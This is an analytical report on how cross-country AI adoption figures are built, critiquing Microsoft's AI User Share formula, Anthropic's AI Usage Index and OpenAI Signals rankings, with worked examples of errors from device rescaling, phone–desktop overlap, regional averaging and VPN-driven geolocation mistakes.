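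Misra and colleagues describe this factor as the share of people with a device, but after rescaling it only loosely matches that share. With the ratios above, the rescaling adds 0.08 to every country's figure. A country with 80 devices per 100 people goes to 88, a rise of a tenth, while one with 2 goes to 10, which multiplies its desktop rate by five. Misra and colleagues added the constant of 0.1 because the poorest countries' estimates might otherwise be "unrealistically low". That worry is reasonable, since without the constant the country with the fewest devices would be estimated to have no AI users. But nobody measured the 0.1, and the poorest countries' figures depend heavily on it.

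The factor also depends on other countries. If people in rich countries buy more tablets and the 90th percentile rises from 0.92 to 1.02, the example country's factor falls from 0.5 to 0.46, so its desktop rate drops from 14% to 12.9% although nothing has changed there.

Counting devices instead of people favours some countries. Someone with an office laptop and a tablet at home counts twice in *r*. Retired people's computers also raise *r*, because the devices are in the numerator but their owners are not in the denominator. If a country has 100 working-age people who own 60 devices and 40 retired people who own 20, its ratio is 0.8, though the working-age people have only 0.6 devices each. Misra and colleagues defend the working-age denominator by citing an early 2024 Pew survey in which only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT, but older people's use has probably grown since.

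Finally, Microsoft applies the Windows users' rate to every PC and tablet, including Macs and iPads. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold. If Windows runs on 60% of a country's devices, and 30% of its Windows users and 45% of its other users visit AI tools, the true rate is 36%, but Microsoft would use 30%. Macs are common in the United States, so if Mac owners do use AI more, this kind of error could partly explain the country's low position.

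### Phones and the overlap

To add phones, Microsoft multiplies the desktop rate *D* by a mobile factor *m*, the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in the country, again from StatCounter. The last step adds the two rates and subtracts the people who use AI on both kinds of device:

$$S = D + mD - D \times mD$$

In the example country, a mobile factor of 1.2 gives a mobile rate of 16.8%. The two rates sum to 30.8%. Subtracting the overlap, which is 14% of 16.8%, or 2.4%, gives a final AI User Share *S* of 28.4%.

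The subtraction is correct only if using AI on a computer and using it on a phone are statistically independent. In the example, independence would mean that 16.8% of the people who use AI on a computer also use it on a phone, the same percentage as among people who never use it on a computer. This is hard to believe, because someone who asks ChatGPT questions at work is surely more likely than average to have its app. Misra and colleagues accept that the true overlap is probably larger and write that the result could be a "slight overestimation", but in the example the error could be large.

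| Calculation for the example country | AI User Share |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's method | 28.4% |
| Without the blend towards the global average | 39.2% |
| With a mobile factor of 0.8 instead of 1.2 | 23.6% |
| With no overlap between desktop and phone users | 30.8% |
| With 60% of desktop AI users also using AI on a phone | 22.4% |
| With complete overlap | 16.8% |

The overlap assumption can also change how countries rank. Suppose another country has a desktop rate of 20% and a mobile factor of 0.4, which gives a mobile rate of 8%. Under independence, its AI User Share is 26.4%, below the example country's 28.4%. With complete overlap, its share is 20%, above the example country's 16.8%.

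The same assumption affects the figures for the top-ranked countries. If phone and desktop traffic were equal in the United Arab Emirates, its latest figure of 73.3% would imply that about 48% of working-age people use AI on a computer and about 48% on a phone. If these were all the same people, the true figure would be about 48%.

Microsoft's mobile factor also relies on StatCounter's ratio for general web traffic, which assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way. The World Bank's 2024 study suggests otherwise, because ChatGPT got a much smaller share of its traffic from mobile devices than Google did. Google's mobile share, roughly 80%, corresponds to a factor of about 4, while ChatGPT's, which was below half, corresponds to a factor under 1. A factor of 4 would give the example country an AI User Share of 62%. Phone use of chatbots has probably grown since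 2024, which would bring the two ratios closer, but the figures for countries that rely heavily on phones may still be too high.

Microsoft prevents extreme results with a cut-off. If a country's mobile factor is more than 1.8 times its regional average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead. A small difference in the factor can therefore cause a large difference in the estimate. Suppose the regional average is 2 and two neighbouring countries both have a desktop rate of 14%. The one with a factor of 3.6 keeps it and has an AI User Share of 57%. The one with a factor of 3.7 gets the average of 2 instead and has a share of 38%. The country that uses phones slightly more would rank far below the other, with a share 19 percentage points lower.

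Microsoft publishes each country's final rate as a data file, but its paper doesn't give any country's opt-in rate, device ratio or mobile factor, so other researchers can't recalculate the ranking under different assumptions.

### Regional averages and connected populations

For 36 of the 147 economies, Microsoft has too little data to apply these steps to each one separately. Misra and colleagues required a minimum amount of traffic and a population of at least 2 million. Where they could, they grouped the countries that fell short into regions and gave each country its region's average. Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda all have an AI User Share of 6.37%, and twelve West African countries, including Nigeria, have 8.71%.

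Some of the groups combine very different economies. Turkmenistan and Afghanistan have the same estimate, 5.15%, although Turkmenistan's GDP per person is about twenty times Afghanistan's. Our World in Data, which republishes the estimates, warns that several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values because they were grouped together.

The averages cause more problems in a second column of the paper's appendix, which gives AI users as a share of people with internet access. The figure is 55% for Burundi and 66% for Uganda. Uganda's is the highest in the world, above Singapore's 61%. Getting 66% from Uganda's 6.37% means assuming that fewer than 10% of Ugandans are online. Tanzania has the same 6.37%, but its figure is only 23% because the method implies that about 28% of Tanzanians are online.

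To illustrate the error, suppose two countries have equal populations, with 30% of people online in one and 10% in the other, and a fifth of connected people use AI in both. The true rates are 6% and 2% of the population, and the regional average is 4%. Applying that average to both countries and dividing by each one's internet access gives 13% of connected people in the first and 40% in the second. AI use among connected people then appears three times as high in the less connected country, although it is the same in both.

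Misra and colleagues mark these countries with a symbol in the appendix and leave them out of the main text's discussion of connected populations. That discussion covers the 15 least connected of the 111 economies that have their own estimates. In those 15, an average of 9% of working-age people use AI, against 17% across all 111. Among connected people, the average is 23% in the 15 and 20% in the other countries. Misra and colleagues conclude that poor access limits AI use more than lack of demand does.

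The conclusion may be right, but it relies on the rescaling in the device factor. A country at the bottom of the device scale, with 2 devices per 100 people, might have a blended share of 28%, a mobile factor of 2 and 27% of its people online. Rescaling turns its 0.02 devices per person into a device factor of 0.1, which gives an AI User Share of 8.2%, or about 30% of connected people. If Microsoft used the unscaled 0.02, the share would be 1.7%, or about 6% of connected people. Countries slightly higher up the scale get a smaller boost, but dividing by a low rate of internet access magnifies any remaining error.

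Misra and colleagues also cite Google Trends as support, because people in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama search for ChatGPT unusually often. This only partly matches the paper's own figures. The shares of connected people in Pakistan (33%) and Panama (26%) are well above the average, but Peru's (16%) is below it, and Sri Lanka's (12%) is among the lower figures in the table.

### The series from 2025 to mid-2026

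Microsoft has published four rounds of estimates. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), it acknowledged that "no single metric is perfect" but called its own the strongest available for comparing countries. The table combines the original paper, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and press accounts of the latest round, released on 21 September 2026.

| AI User Share | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
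|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
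| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Press accounts disagree about the latest figure for the United Arab Emirates. The 凤凰网 article gives 70.1%, but البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), a longer account from an Emirati newspaper, and Nam's *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (2026) both give 73.3%. The higher figure is almost certainly correct. The country's first-quarter figure was 70.1%, which the 凤凰网 article probably repeated by mistake. Jassem (2026), in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, also described the country as pulling further ahead of Singapore, which it led by 6.7 percentage points in the first quarter. A figure of 73.3% would widen that lead to 9 points, while 70.1% would narrow it to 5.8. Nam's article appeared in November and still used the second-quarter figures.

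The switch from half-years to quarters makes it hard to judge how fast AI use is growing. The world rate rose by 1.5 percentage points between the second and third rounds and by 1.0 point between the third and fourth. If each figure is an average over its period, the midpoints of the second and third periods are four and a half months apart and those of the third and fourth are three months apart, so the rate rose by about 0.33 points a month both times. If each figure describes the end of its period, both gaps are three months and growth slowed by a third. Either reading is possible, because Our World in Data labels the second round as use during the second half of 2025, while Microsoft's map for the third carries the label "March 2026".

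The first round covers an even less precise period. Misra and colleagues pooled data going back to late 2024 to make the estimates more stable, and this noticeably changed China's figure, which was 15.4% in the pooled table but 20% on a three-month average in the same paper.

Microsoft's main message about the series is that the gap between the Global North and the Global South is widening. The gap did grow in percentage points, from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, but it barely changed in relative terms. The northern rate was 1.75 times the southern one at the start and 1.78 times at the end. Microsoft also wrote that adoption in the North grew more than twice as fast as in the South in the first quarter of 2026. That is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3), but relative to the earlier rates, the North grew by 11% and the South by 9%. Even if both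 rates grew by the same proportion, the gap in points would widen because the North started higher.

Microsoft has not announced a new method. Its first-quarter report refers readers to the 2025 paper for details, and البيان lists the same adjustments for the second quarter, including one for internet penetration, the share of people who are online. But the paper's formulas have no term for internet penetration, which Misra and colleagues use only to calculate use among connected people. Microsoft's summary may be imprecise, or the company may have added a step that it has not described.

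It is also unclear whether Microsoft has updated its list of AI tools since the paper came out. If the list is still the original 19, people who use only newer products are not counted, and the series understates growth. If Microsoft has added tools, some of the growth since 2025 comes from counting more products.

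## Usage data released by AI companies

Microsoft has to estimate chatbot use on phones and Macs from what it sees on Windows, but OpenAI and Anthropic can measure the use of their own chatbots directly because every message reaches their servers. They know when each message was sent and from which account, payment plan and internet address, which is far more detail than any clickstream panel offers.

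Anthropic and OpenAI have data only on their own services, though. Anthropic has no record of a Canadian who uses only ChatGPT, and neither company has data on people who use no chatbot. So neither can use its logs to calculate the share of a country's people who use AI. Instead, Anthropic publishes an index that compares countries' use of Claude, and OpenAI publishes a ranking.

### The Anthropic AI Usage Index

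Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

$$\text{AUI} = \frac{\text{country's share of Claude.ai use}}{\text{country's share of the working-age population}}$$

An index of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as expected for its population, and an index of 2 means twice as much.

Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) reports that Australia accounted for 1.6% of Claude.ai use in February 2026 and had an index of 4.1. The index is a country's share of use divided by its share of the working-age population, so Australia's share of that population is about 0.39%.

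That is too high for a share of the whole world. Australia has about 17.5 million people aged 15 to 64, the age range given in the data site Baselight's copy of the dataset's documentation. The world has roughly 5.3 billion, so Australia's share is 0.33%, which would give an index of 4.8. Anthropic must be dividing by a smaller population.

In August 2025, the United States had 21.6% of Claude use and an index of 3.62, which implies that it had 6.0% of the working-age population used to calculate the index. India had 7.2% of use and an index of 0.27, which implies about 27%. The United States has some 220 million working-age people and India some 990 million, so both figures imply a total of about 3.7 billion, which is 1.6 billion less than the world's working-age population. China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, accounts for almost a billion of the difference, and Russia, Iran and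 other countries without Claude could account for much of the rest. The total therefore very probably covers only the countries where people can use Claude. It includes countries with no conversations in the sample, because Appel and colleagues gave those an index of zero.

Australia's figures suggest that the denominator later changed.

| Australia | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Claude.ai use | 1.9% | 1.6% |
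| AUI | 4.10 | 4.1 |
| Implied share of working-age population | 0.46% | 0.39% |
| Place in the AUI ranking | 3rd | 7th |

Australia's implied population share fell from 0.46% in August to 0.39% in February, a difference too large to come from rounding. Either Anthropic added countries to the denominator or it calculated Australia's 1.6% share of Claude use on a different basis. With the August population share, the February index would have been about 3.5. Australia's index therefore stayed about the same even though its share of Claude use fell by about a sixth.

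A country's rank in each release shows its change over time more reliably than its index does, because a larger denominator raises every country's index in the same proportion. Australia dropped from third to seventh, behind Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada.

Even a real fall in the index does not mean that people in a country use Claude less. Countries' shares of Claude conversations add up to 100%, so one country can gain only if another loses. According to ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*, Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's app had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, 7.4 times as many as a year earlier. If conversations grew at the same pace, a country whose conversations quadrupled would have seen both its share and its index fall by about 46%. Australians may well have used Claude far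 more in February 2026 than six months earlier. The index also can't show how fast AI is spreading worldwide, because its population-weighted average is 1 in every release.

The index also counts conversations instead of people. A country with 10,000 Claude users who each start 20 conversations a month gets the same index as an equally populous country with 40,000 users who each start five. Both produce 200,000 conversations, although the adoption rate is four times as high in the second. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that one person may supply several conversations, but add that earlier work found little difference between sampling by conversation and sampling by user. That work probably did not check whether country rankings would change, because Anthropic had not published country figures before.

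### Samples, minimum counts and results

Appel and colleagues randomly sampled 1 million conversations from free and Pro accounts between 4 and 11 August 2025. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) sampled another million from 13 to 20 November 2025 and added Max, a more expensive plan. Both samples exclude conversations that Anthropic flagged as possible safety violations and traffic that its geolocation provider identified as coming from a VPN or hosting service. The country figures also exclude use through the API.

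To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds data for any country with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. It uses a higher minimum of 200 conversations for its charts and its analysis of income. The margin of error from random sampling alone is about 14% either way for a count of 200 and about 50% for a count of 15. Malta had 283 conversations and an index of 2.83 in August 2025, so its true index could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.2. Canada (2.91), Switzerland (2.81), Luxembourg (2.74) and the United Kingdom (2.67) all fall within that range, so their order relative to Malta is not a reliable ranking. The margin is wider if a few heavy users supplied many of Malta's conversations.

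The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be sampling error. In August 2025 Israel led with 7.00, followed by Singapore (4.57), Australia (4.10), New Zealand (4.05) and South Korea (3.73). The United States had 3.62, France 1.94, Japan 1.86 and Germany 1.84. Indonesia (0.36), India (0.27) and Nigeria (0.2) were well below 1. By November the concentration of use across countries had hardly changed, and Anthropic saw no sign of low-use countries catching up or leading ones pulling away.

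Anthropic (2026) changed its method again in its June 2026 report. It now samples conversations at a higher rate, publishes monthly totals, and combines ordinary chats with Cowork, its agent for office tasks. If the earlier samples included only chats, countries whose users adopted Cowork early will appear to have increased their usage relative to other countries.

### Income and the Seychelles

Claude use rises with national income. Appel and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of each country's index and its GDP per working-age person. The slope was 0.69, so a country with twice the GDP per working-age person had an index about 1.6 times as high on average. Income accounted for 71% of the variation between countries (R² = 0.71). The November sample also gave a slope of about 0.7. Anthropic warns that income may be a proxy for other conditions rather than a cause of use,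 but its summary of the August results raised the possibility that AI could widen income gaps between countries.

The blog post *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) challenged the income finding after the *Financial Times* reported it as a warning about inequality. The blogger split the countries in Anthropic's November data into three equal groups by income and fitted a separate line to each. The link between income and Claude use weakened in all three groups, and the blogger wrote that it largely disappeared among middle-income countries.

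The Seychelles, a small island state in the middle group, had an index many times higher than any similar country. The blogger thought VPN or proxy traffic was a plausible cause and excluded the country. Among the remaining 37 middle-income countries, the slope was 0.44, compared with 0.71 for all countries, and income explained only about 17% of the variation. The August data gave a similar slope. The blogger suggested that education, connectivity, language or regulation might matter more than income in these countries, or that ChatGPT might be more popular than Claude in some of them.

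A footnote in Anthropic's January report explains that the company excluded the Seychelles from all its geographic analyses because much of the country's traffic was abusive. The blogger was therefore wrong to believe that Anthropic had failed to remove it, and removing it does not correct Anthropic's result. The Seychelles does show how fragile an index for a tiny country can be. In August 2025 its index was between 0.37 and 0.85, in the second-lowest quarter of countries, and probably came from fewer than 20 conversations, since the country has only about 85,000 working-age people.

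The split by income needs a closer look, because a narrower range of incomes lowers R² even when the relationship is the same everywhere. R² compares the variation that income explains with all the variation in Claude use. Middle-income countries have similar incomes, so income has little variation to explain, while language, regulation and everything else vary as much as before. If *k* is the variance of log income within the group divided by its variance across all countries, the expected value is:

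$$R^2_{\text{group}} = \frac{k\,R^2}{k\,R^2 + (1 - R^2)}$$

If log incomes are spread evenly from poorest to richest, the variance within the middle third is one-ninth of the overall variance. If they follow a bell curve, it is about 6%. With an overall R² of 71%, the formula gives an R² within the middle third of 21% for the even spread and 13% for the bell curve.

| | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
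| All countries, August 2025 | 0.69 | 71% |
| Middle-income countries without the Seychelles | 0.44 | 17% |
| Middle third, if one line fits every country | 0.69 | 13–21% |

The drop in R² to 17% is therefore about what one would expect if income mattered just as much in middle-income countries as elsewhere. The lower slope is better evidence for the blogger's claim, because a narrow range of incomes makes a slope less precise but doesn't push it down. With 37 countries and an R² of 17%, though, the slope's standard error is about 0.16, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, which excludes zero and includes 0.71. The similar result from August adds little, because both samples consist mostly of the same countries with the same incomes.

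The income link may be flatter among middle-income countries, but the data aren't enough to confirm this, and they don't show that the link vanishes. The split does show that income is a poor guide to which of two middle-income countries uses Claude more, and that predictions of one such country's use from its GDP will often be far off.

The same post disputed Anthropic's finding that the gaps between countries were stable. Between August and November the median high-income country's figure rose by 26%, the median low-income country's by 22% and the median middle-income country's by 14%. If these are changes in the index, it is odd that all three are positive, because the index's weighted average can't rise. A few large countries may have fallen in the index, or the denominator may already have changed by November. A new denominator would raise all three groups in the same proportion, so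 it wouldn't explain the middle group's slower growth. The figures cover only one three-month change, and the blogger called them inconclusive.

### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI's country data contain less information than Anthropic's. OpenAI Signals, a quarterly public data series launched in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person but does not publish the number of messages. Readers can learn that Austria came 11th in the first quarter of 2026, but not how far it was behind the leaders.

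The ranking covers Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, which individuals usually manage themselves. OpenAI leaves out its enterprise and education products and Codex, its coding agent. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on the accompanying notes, that the ranking also excludes people under 18, people who have deleted their accounts, and people who don't let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI also withholds figures for small groups and adds random noise so that nobody can work out what an individual did.

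Excluding under-18s and people who opt out of training could affect countries unequally. Suppose every adult in two countries sends ten messages a month, but under-18s are 20% of the population in one and 50% in the other. If OpenAI divides by all residents, the first country's figure is eight messages per person and the second's is five. Many of the countries with the youngest populations are in Africa. Training opt-outs would have a similar effect if people in some countries opt out more often, as Windows users in parts of Europe do with diagnostic data.

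The list of ranked countries has also grown. The February version of OpenAI's *Signals data* (2026) ranked 118 countries, leaving out those with fewer than 5 million people and seven where the company does not operate. By the second quarter, the ranking covered 144 countries, including Uruguay, which has about 3.5 million people. If ten of the added countries rank above a country, it drops ten places even if its use has not changed. OpenAI can avoid this by ranking the same list of countries in both quarters, but a reader who compares an early download with a later one may not notice the problem.

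#### Two quarters of rank changes

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists the countries that climbed furthest in rank between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The Dominican Republic rose from 53rd to 44th, Haiti from 91st to 82nd, Japan from 43rd to 35th, Costa Rica from 38th to 33rd and Austria from 15th to 11th. OpenAI cautioned that these changes show relative movement, not total usage.

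OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most in the second quarter. Costa Rica rose in two consecutive quarters, which is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI drew a larger conclusion this time, writing that countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania were catching up with early adopters and that "the adoption gap is closing".

Changes in rank can't show whether the gap between rich and poor countries is closing. A rise in rank shows only that a country's messages per person grew faster than those of the countries it passed. Suppose the leading country goes from 60 messages per person to 70, while the country in 40th place goes from 20 to 22 and climbs to 32nd by overtaking eight countries bunched between those two figures. The leader's advantage still grows, from 40 messages to 48 and from 3 times to nearly 3.2 times. Countries in the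 crowded middle of a ranking can jump many places with a small increase, while a country near the top may gain a great deal and not move. Rank changes also add up to zero, so whenever ranks change, some countries climb, whether the gap is closing or widening.

OpenAI has stronger evidence of growth in poorer countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) charts weekly users in each region relative to July 2023, and use grew fastest in Africa and Asia. But the charts don't give absolute numbers either, and as with Microsoft's series, relative growth doesn't show whether the percentage-point gap in adoption is closing.

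A country's messages per person can also rise without any new users. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If 10% of a country's people use ChatGPT and nobody joins, that increase could raise messages per person by half while the adoption rate stays at 10%. A Signals rank therefore depends on both how many people use ChatGPT and how much each of them uses it.

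#### The third-quarter release

OpenAI updated the series on 26 October 2026 with data up to September. *Signals individual data* (2026) still shows countries only by rank, and the company's announcement, *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), focused on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries. Rijo checked all 24 data files and found that work-related requests had fallen from 51.6% of the total in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%.

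These falls matter for the country ranking because some of the work has probably moved to products that OpenAI doesn't count there. In May, the company suggested that technical work was shifting to coding agents. If a quarter of a country's work-related messages moved from personal accounts to accounts that employers buy, its counted messages would drop by 8% at September's work share. The country could then lose several places because its firms had adopted AI more seriously. Countries where companies buy the most enterprise accounts, probably rich ones, are the most exposed to this error.

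The series can change between releases. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* for the first release describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month, and the October release uses 1 million. Southern (2026) noted in *ChatGPT Data* that the share of messages seeking information had risen by less than earlier data showed. A larger sample should make the estimates more precise, but combining figures from different releases is risky, as with Similarweb's revised estimates.

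### Whose customers the maps show

A company's usage map reflects where its product is popular as well as where people use AI. If 40% of working-age people use a chatbot in each of two countries, but one in ten of those users chooses Claude in the first country and one in twenty in the second, the first country's AUI will be twice as high, assuming Claude users in both use it equally often. Claude is also popular with programmers, so a country's AUI depends partly on how many software developers it has and which chatbot they prefer. Coding made up over half of Claude use in India in August 2025, compared with roughly a third worldwide. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's app at 1 billion monthly users, about 18 times its figure for Claude. This larger share makes OpenAI's map a better guide to chatbot use in general, but the map will still understate use in countries with a strong local rival.

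Prices affect counts of messages or conversations more than counts of people. Free plans limit how much a person can use a chatbot, so users in a country where few people can afford a subscription will send fewer messages than the same number of users in a richer country. OpenAI sells a cheaper plan called Go, and a price cut or free offer in one country could raise that country's rank within a quarter.

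Language has a similar influence. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mostly write in a language other than English, and Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest as a share of users since July 2023. If a new model handles Burmese much better, messages from Myanmar may rise even if people's interest in AI has not changed, and the two explanations can't be distinguished in the logs.

Both maps have gaps for blocked countries, and some residents of those countries are counted elsewhere because they connect through a VPN. Some gaps cover only part of a country. Anthropic does not operate in Crimea or the other Ukrainian regions under Russian occupation, so if its population figure for Ukraine includes the people there, the country's index is too low.

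Both companies also have reasons to prefer some results to others. Anthropic published its Australian figures to mark a new Sydney office and an agreement with the Australian government. The article correctly listed Australia "among the leading adopters of Claude" but did not mention that it had fallen from third place to seventh. OpenAI wrote in August that the gap between countries was closing, yet its separate report on what it calls the "capability overhang" stressed that leading countries use three times as many "thinking capabilities" per person as lagging ones. These statements concern different measures and could both be true, but each could also help a company that wants governments to see AI as widely shared and to invest in catching up.

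The companies' interests affect which figures they release and how they describe them, though none of this suggests that either company falsifies its numbers. Outsiders can correct for that influence only if they have the underlying data. Anthropic publishes each country's share and index, which allowed a blogger to rerun its income analysis within a week of the January report. Nobody can do the same with OpenAI's ranks, because a rank doesn't show how many more messages one country sends than another. OpenAI must already have messages per person for every country it ranks, and could publish those figures with the same privacy noise.

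## Users counted in the wrong country

Even if OpenAI published messages per person, each country's figure would be right only if the company had assigned messages to the right country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Semrush all rely on IP geolocation, which locates a connection rather than the person using it.

### From an internet address to a country

Every request to a website carries an IP address, which tells the site where to send its reply. Regional registries allocate blocks of these addresses to internet providers, companies and universities. Database firms start from the registries' records, add network measurements and corrections from providers, and sell a table that matches each block to a country. A website or analytics firm then looks up each visitor's address in the table.

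A VPN can give a user an IP address in another country, and so can a company network. If a multinational routes the traffic of 100,000 employees outside Ireland through an Irish gateway, and 60% of them use a chatbot, Ireland's user count rises by 60,000, or about 1.7% of its roughly 3.5 million working-age people. Satellite internet customers can also appear to be in a neighbouring country if their ground station is there.

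Mobile roaming can misplace users in a way that makes adoption rates more accurate. Phone operators often carry a roaming customer's data back to the home network, so a French tourist in Thailand appears to be in France. That is the right country for an adoption rate, which is supposed to count residents. If the tourist switches to the hotel's wi-fi, she counts as a user in Thailand.

Published accuracy figures for country-level geolocation are high. MaxMind, a large seller of geolocation databases, has advertised 99.8%. *IP Geolocation Databases: Unreliable?* (Poese, Uhlig and colleagues, 2011) checked several databases against a large European internet provider's own records and concluded that they could be trusted for countries but not for cities. Even a small error rate can distort the figures for a small country. If 0.2% of a billion chatbot users are counted in the wrong country, and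 a twentieth of those are assigned to a country with 4 million working-age people, its measured adoption rate rises by 2.5 percentage points.

The larger problem is that these figures measure whether the database puts the address in the right place. If someone in Tehran uses a VPN server in Amsterdam, a database that places the address in Amsterdam is counted as correct. An accuracy of 99.8% therefore doesn't account for errors caused by VPNs.

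### Filters and warnings

Of the methods described so far, only Anthropic's removes VPN traffic outright. It also drops traffic from anycast addresses, which several locations share. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which accompanied the first Signals release, cautions that the company's location data may be wrong for VPNs, proxies and mobile networks, but describes no filter for such traffic. OpenAI does remove messages from banned accounts, which may exclude some people who connect from countries where it does not operate.

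| Figure | How it assigns a country | What it does about VPNs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic AI Usage Index | IP address | Removes traffic the provider has flagged |
| OpenAI Signals | IP address | Warns |
| World Bank rates, from Semrush | IP address | Warns |
| OECD rates, from Similarweb | IP address and other signals | Credits a day's visits to the first country |
| Microsoft's AI User Share | Not stated | Not stated |

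App-store figures largely avoid the problem because a store assigns each download to the country where the customer's account is registered. But a person in a blocked country often has to register an account elsewhere to get the app, and the download is then counted there.

The accuracy of Anthropic's filter depends on its provider's list of addresses. IPinfo, a company that sells such lists, tracks 187 VPN providers. Its database, described in IPinfo's *IP Privacy Detection Extended Database*, marks addresses linked to VPNs, proxies, hosting centres, relays and Tor, a network that hides users by passing their traffic through several volunteers' computers. Servers in data centres are fairly easy to list, but residential proxies are harder because they send traffic through ordinary household connections. IPinfo began listing residential proxies in January 2025 with 20 million addresses and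 had 148 million by the end of the year. Mobile proxies use phone companies' addresses, which thousands of genuine customers may share, so a filter that drops one of these addresses also drops people who were counted in the right country.

Filtering out VPN and relay traffic undercounts users even when the list of addresses is perfect. If a tenth of a country's chatbot users always leave a VPN on, the filter removes all of them, and the country's figure falls by a tenth. Some relays hide a user's address but preserve the country, so removing their traffic discards users who were counted in the right country.

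### A blocked market and a small neighbour

Suppose a company has blocked its chatbot in a country, but 20 million people there still use the chatbot through VPNs. Of these, 2%, or 400,000, choose a server in a small country. The small country has 4 million working-age people and 1.6 million real users, so its true adoption rate is 40%. If the VPN users are counted there too, it appears to have 2 million users and a rate of 50%.

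| | Blocked country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 40% |
| No VPN filter | 0% | 50% |
| Filter that catches 80% of VPN users | 0% | 42% |
| Perfect filter | 0% | 40% |

Filtering out misplaced users can correct the small country's rate but not the blocked country's, because it doesn't add those users to the count for the country where they live. A perfect filter also makes the world total less accurate, because it removes all 20 million users, who would otherwise be counted somewhere. That lowers the rate for the world's 5.3 billion working-age people by about 0.4 points.

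Liu and colleagues wrote that VPNs distort the figures more in smaller or offshore economies than in large markets. That is true of countries that gain misplaced users, because those users make up a smaller share of a large population.

The claim fails for countries that lose users, because their loss depends on the share of their users who connect through VPNs, whatever the country's size. In a fully blocked market that share is 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI listed seven countries where it did not operate: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. China has more internet users than any other country, and Russia is one of the largest markets in Europe.

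In conference slides, Liu and colleagues at the World Bank left China and other countries with limited access to ChatGPT out of their regressions on what drives adoption. This keeps those countries' false zeros out of the results, but their users may still add to the totals of the countries where their VPN servers are.

VPN users in China may be inflating Singapore's figure. Liu and colleagues estimated that 80% of Singapore's internet users used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with around 50% in the next four countries, Luxembourg, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Denmark. Singapore has about 5.7 million internet users, so its 30-point lead amounts to 1.7 million people, or 0.15% of China's 1.1 billion internet users. VPN use in China could therefore explain the whole lead, but Semrush's weak coverage of China makes that less likely, because Semrush can only assign the wrong country to people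 whose browsing it records.

Double-counted devices could also explain Singapore's lead, and some of the lead is probably real. Singapore came second in Anthropic's index in August 2025, after Anthropic had removed known VPN traffic. The Netherlands is a better candidate for a VPN effect in OpenAI's ranking, because many VPN services run servers there and OpenAI doesn't describe any filter for them. The example country codes in OpenAI's first data dictionary, apparently from the top six rows of its 2025 table, are those of Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and Finland. But the Netherlands also ranked ninth in Microsoft's first table, so it would probably be near the top even without VPN users.

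### Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis

Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis topped the World Bank's 2024 ranking of countries by ChatGPT visits per internet user. Misra and colleagues suggested that this was due to a few "power users" or the difficulty of measuring traffic in tiny populations, but did not mention VPNs.

Both explanations are possible, because a small number of people can change the average in a small country. St Kitts and Nevis has roughly 40,000 internet users. In April 2024 people in high-income countries averaged 0.89 ChatGPT visits per internet user. Raising St Kitts and Nevis from that level to 1.5 would take about 24,000 extra visits a month. Those visits could come from about 240 residents making 100 visits each, or from about 4,600 foreigners on a local VPN server making the average of 5.2 visits each.

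Sampling makes heavy use an even more plausible explanation. If a clickstream panel covered one in a thousand of the country's internet users, it would have 40 members. A single member who opened ChatGPT 120 times in a month would add three visits per internet user to the national figure, more than three times the average for rich countries. One heavy user who happened to be on the panel could therefore raise the figure this much, even if the country had no unusual number of heavy users.

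Figures for offshore economies have an extra source of error, because a geolocation database may assign an address block to the country where a hosting firm registered it, even if the servers are elsewhere. A similar mismatch may explain the abusive traffic that led Anthropic to exclude the Seychelles.

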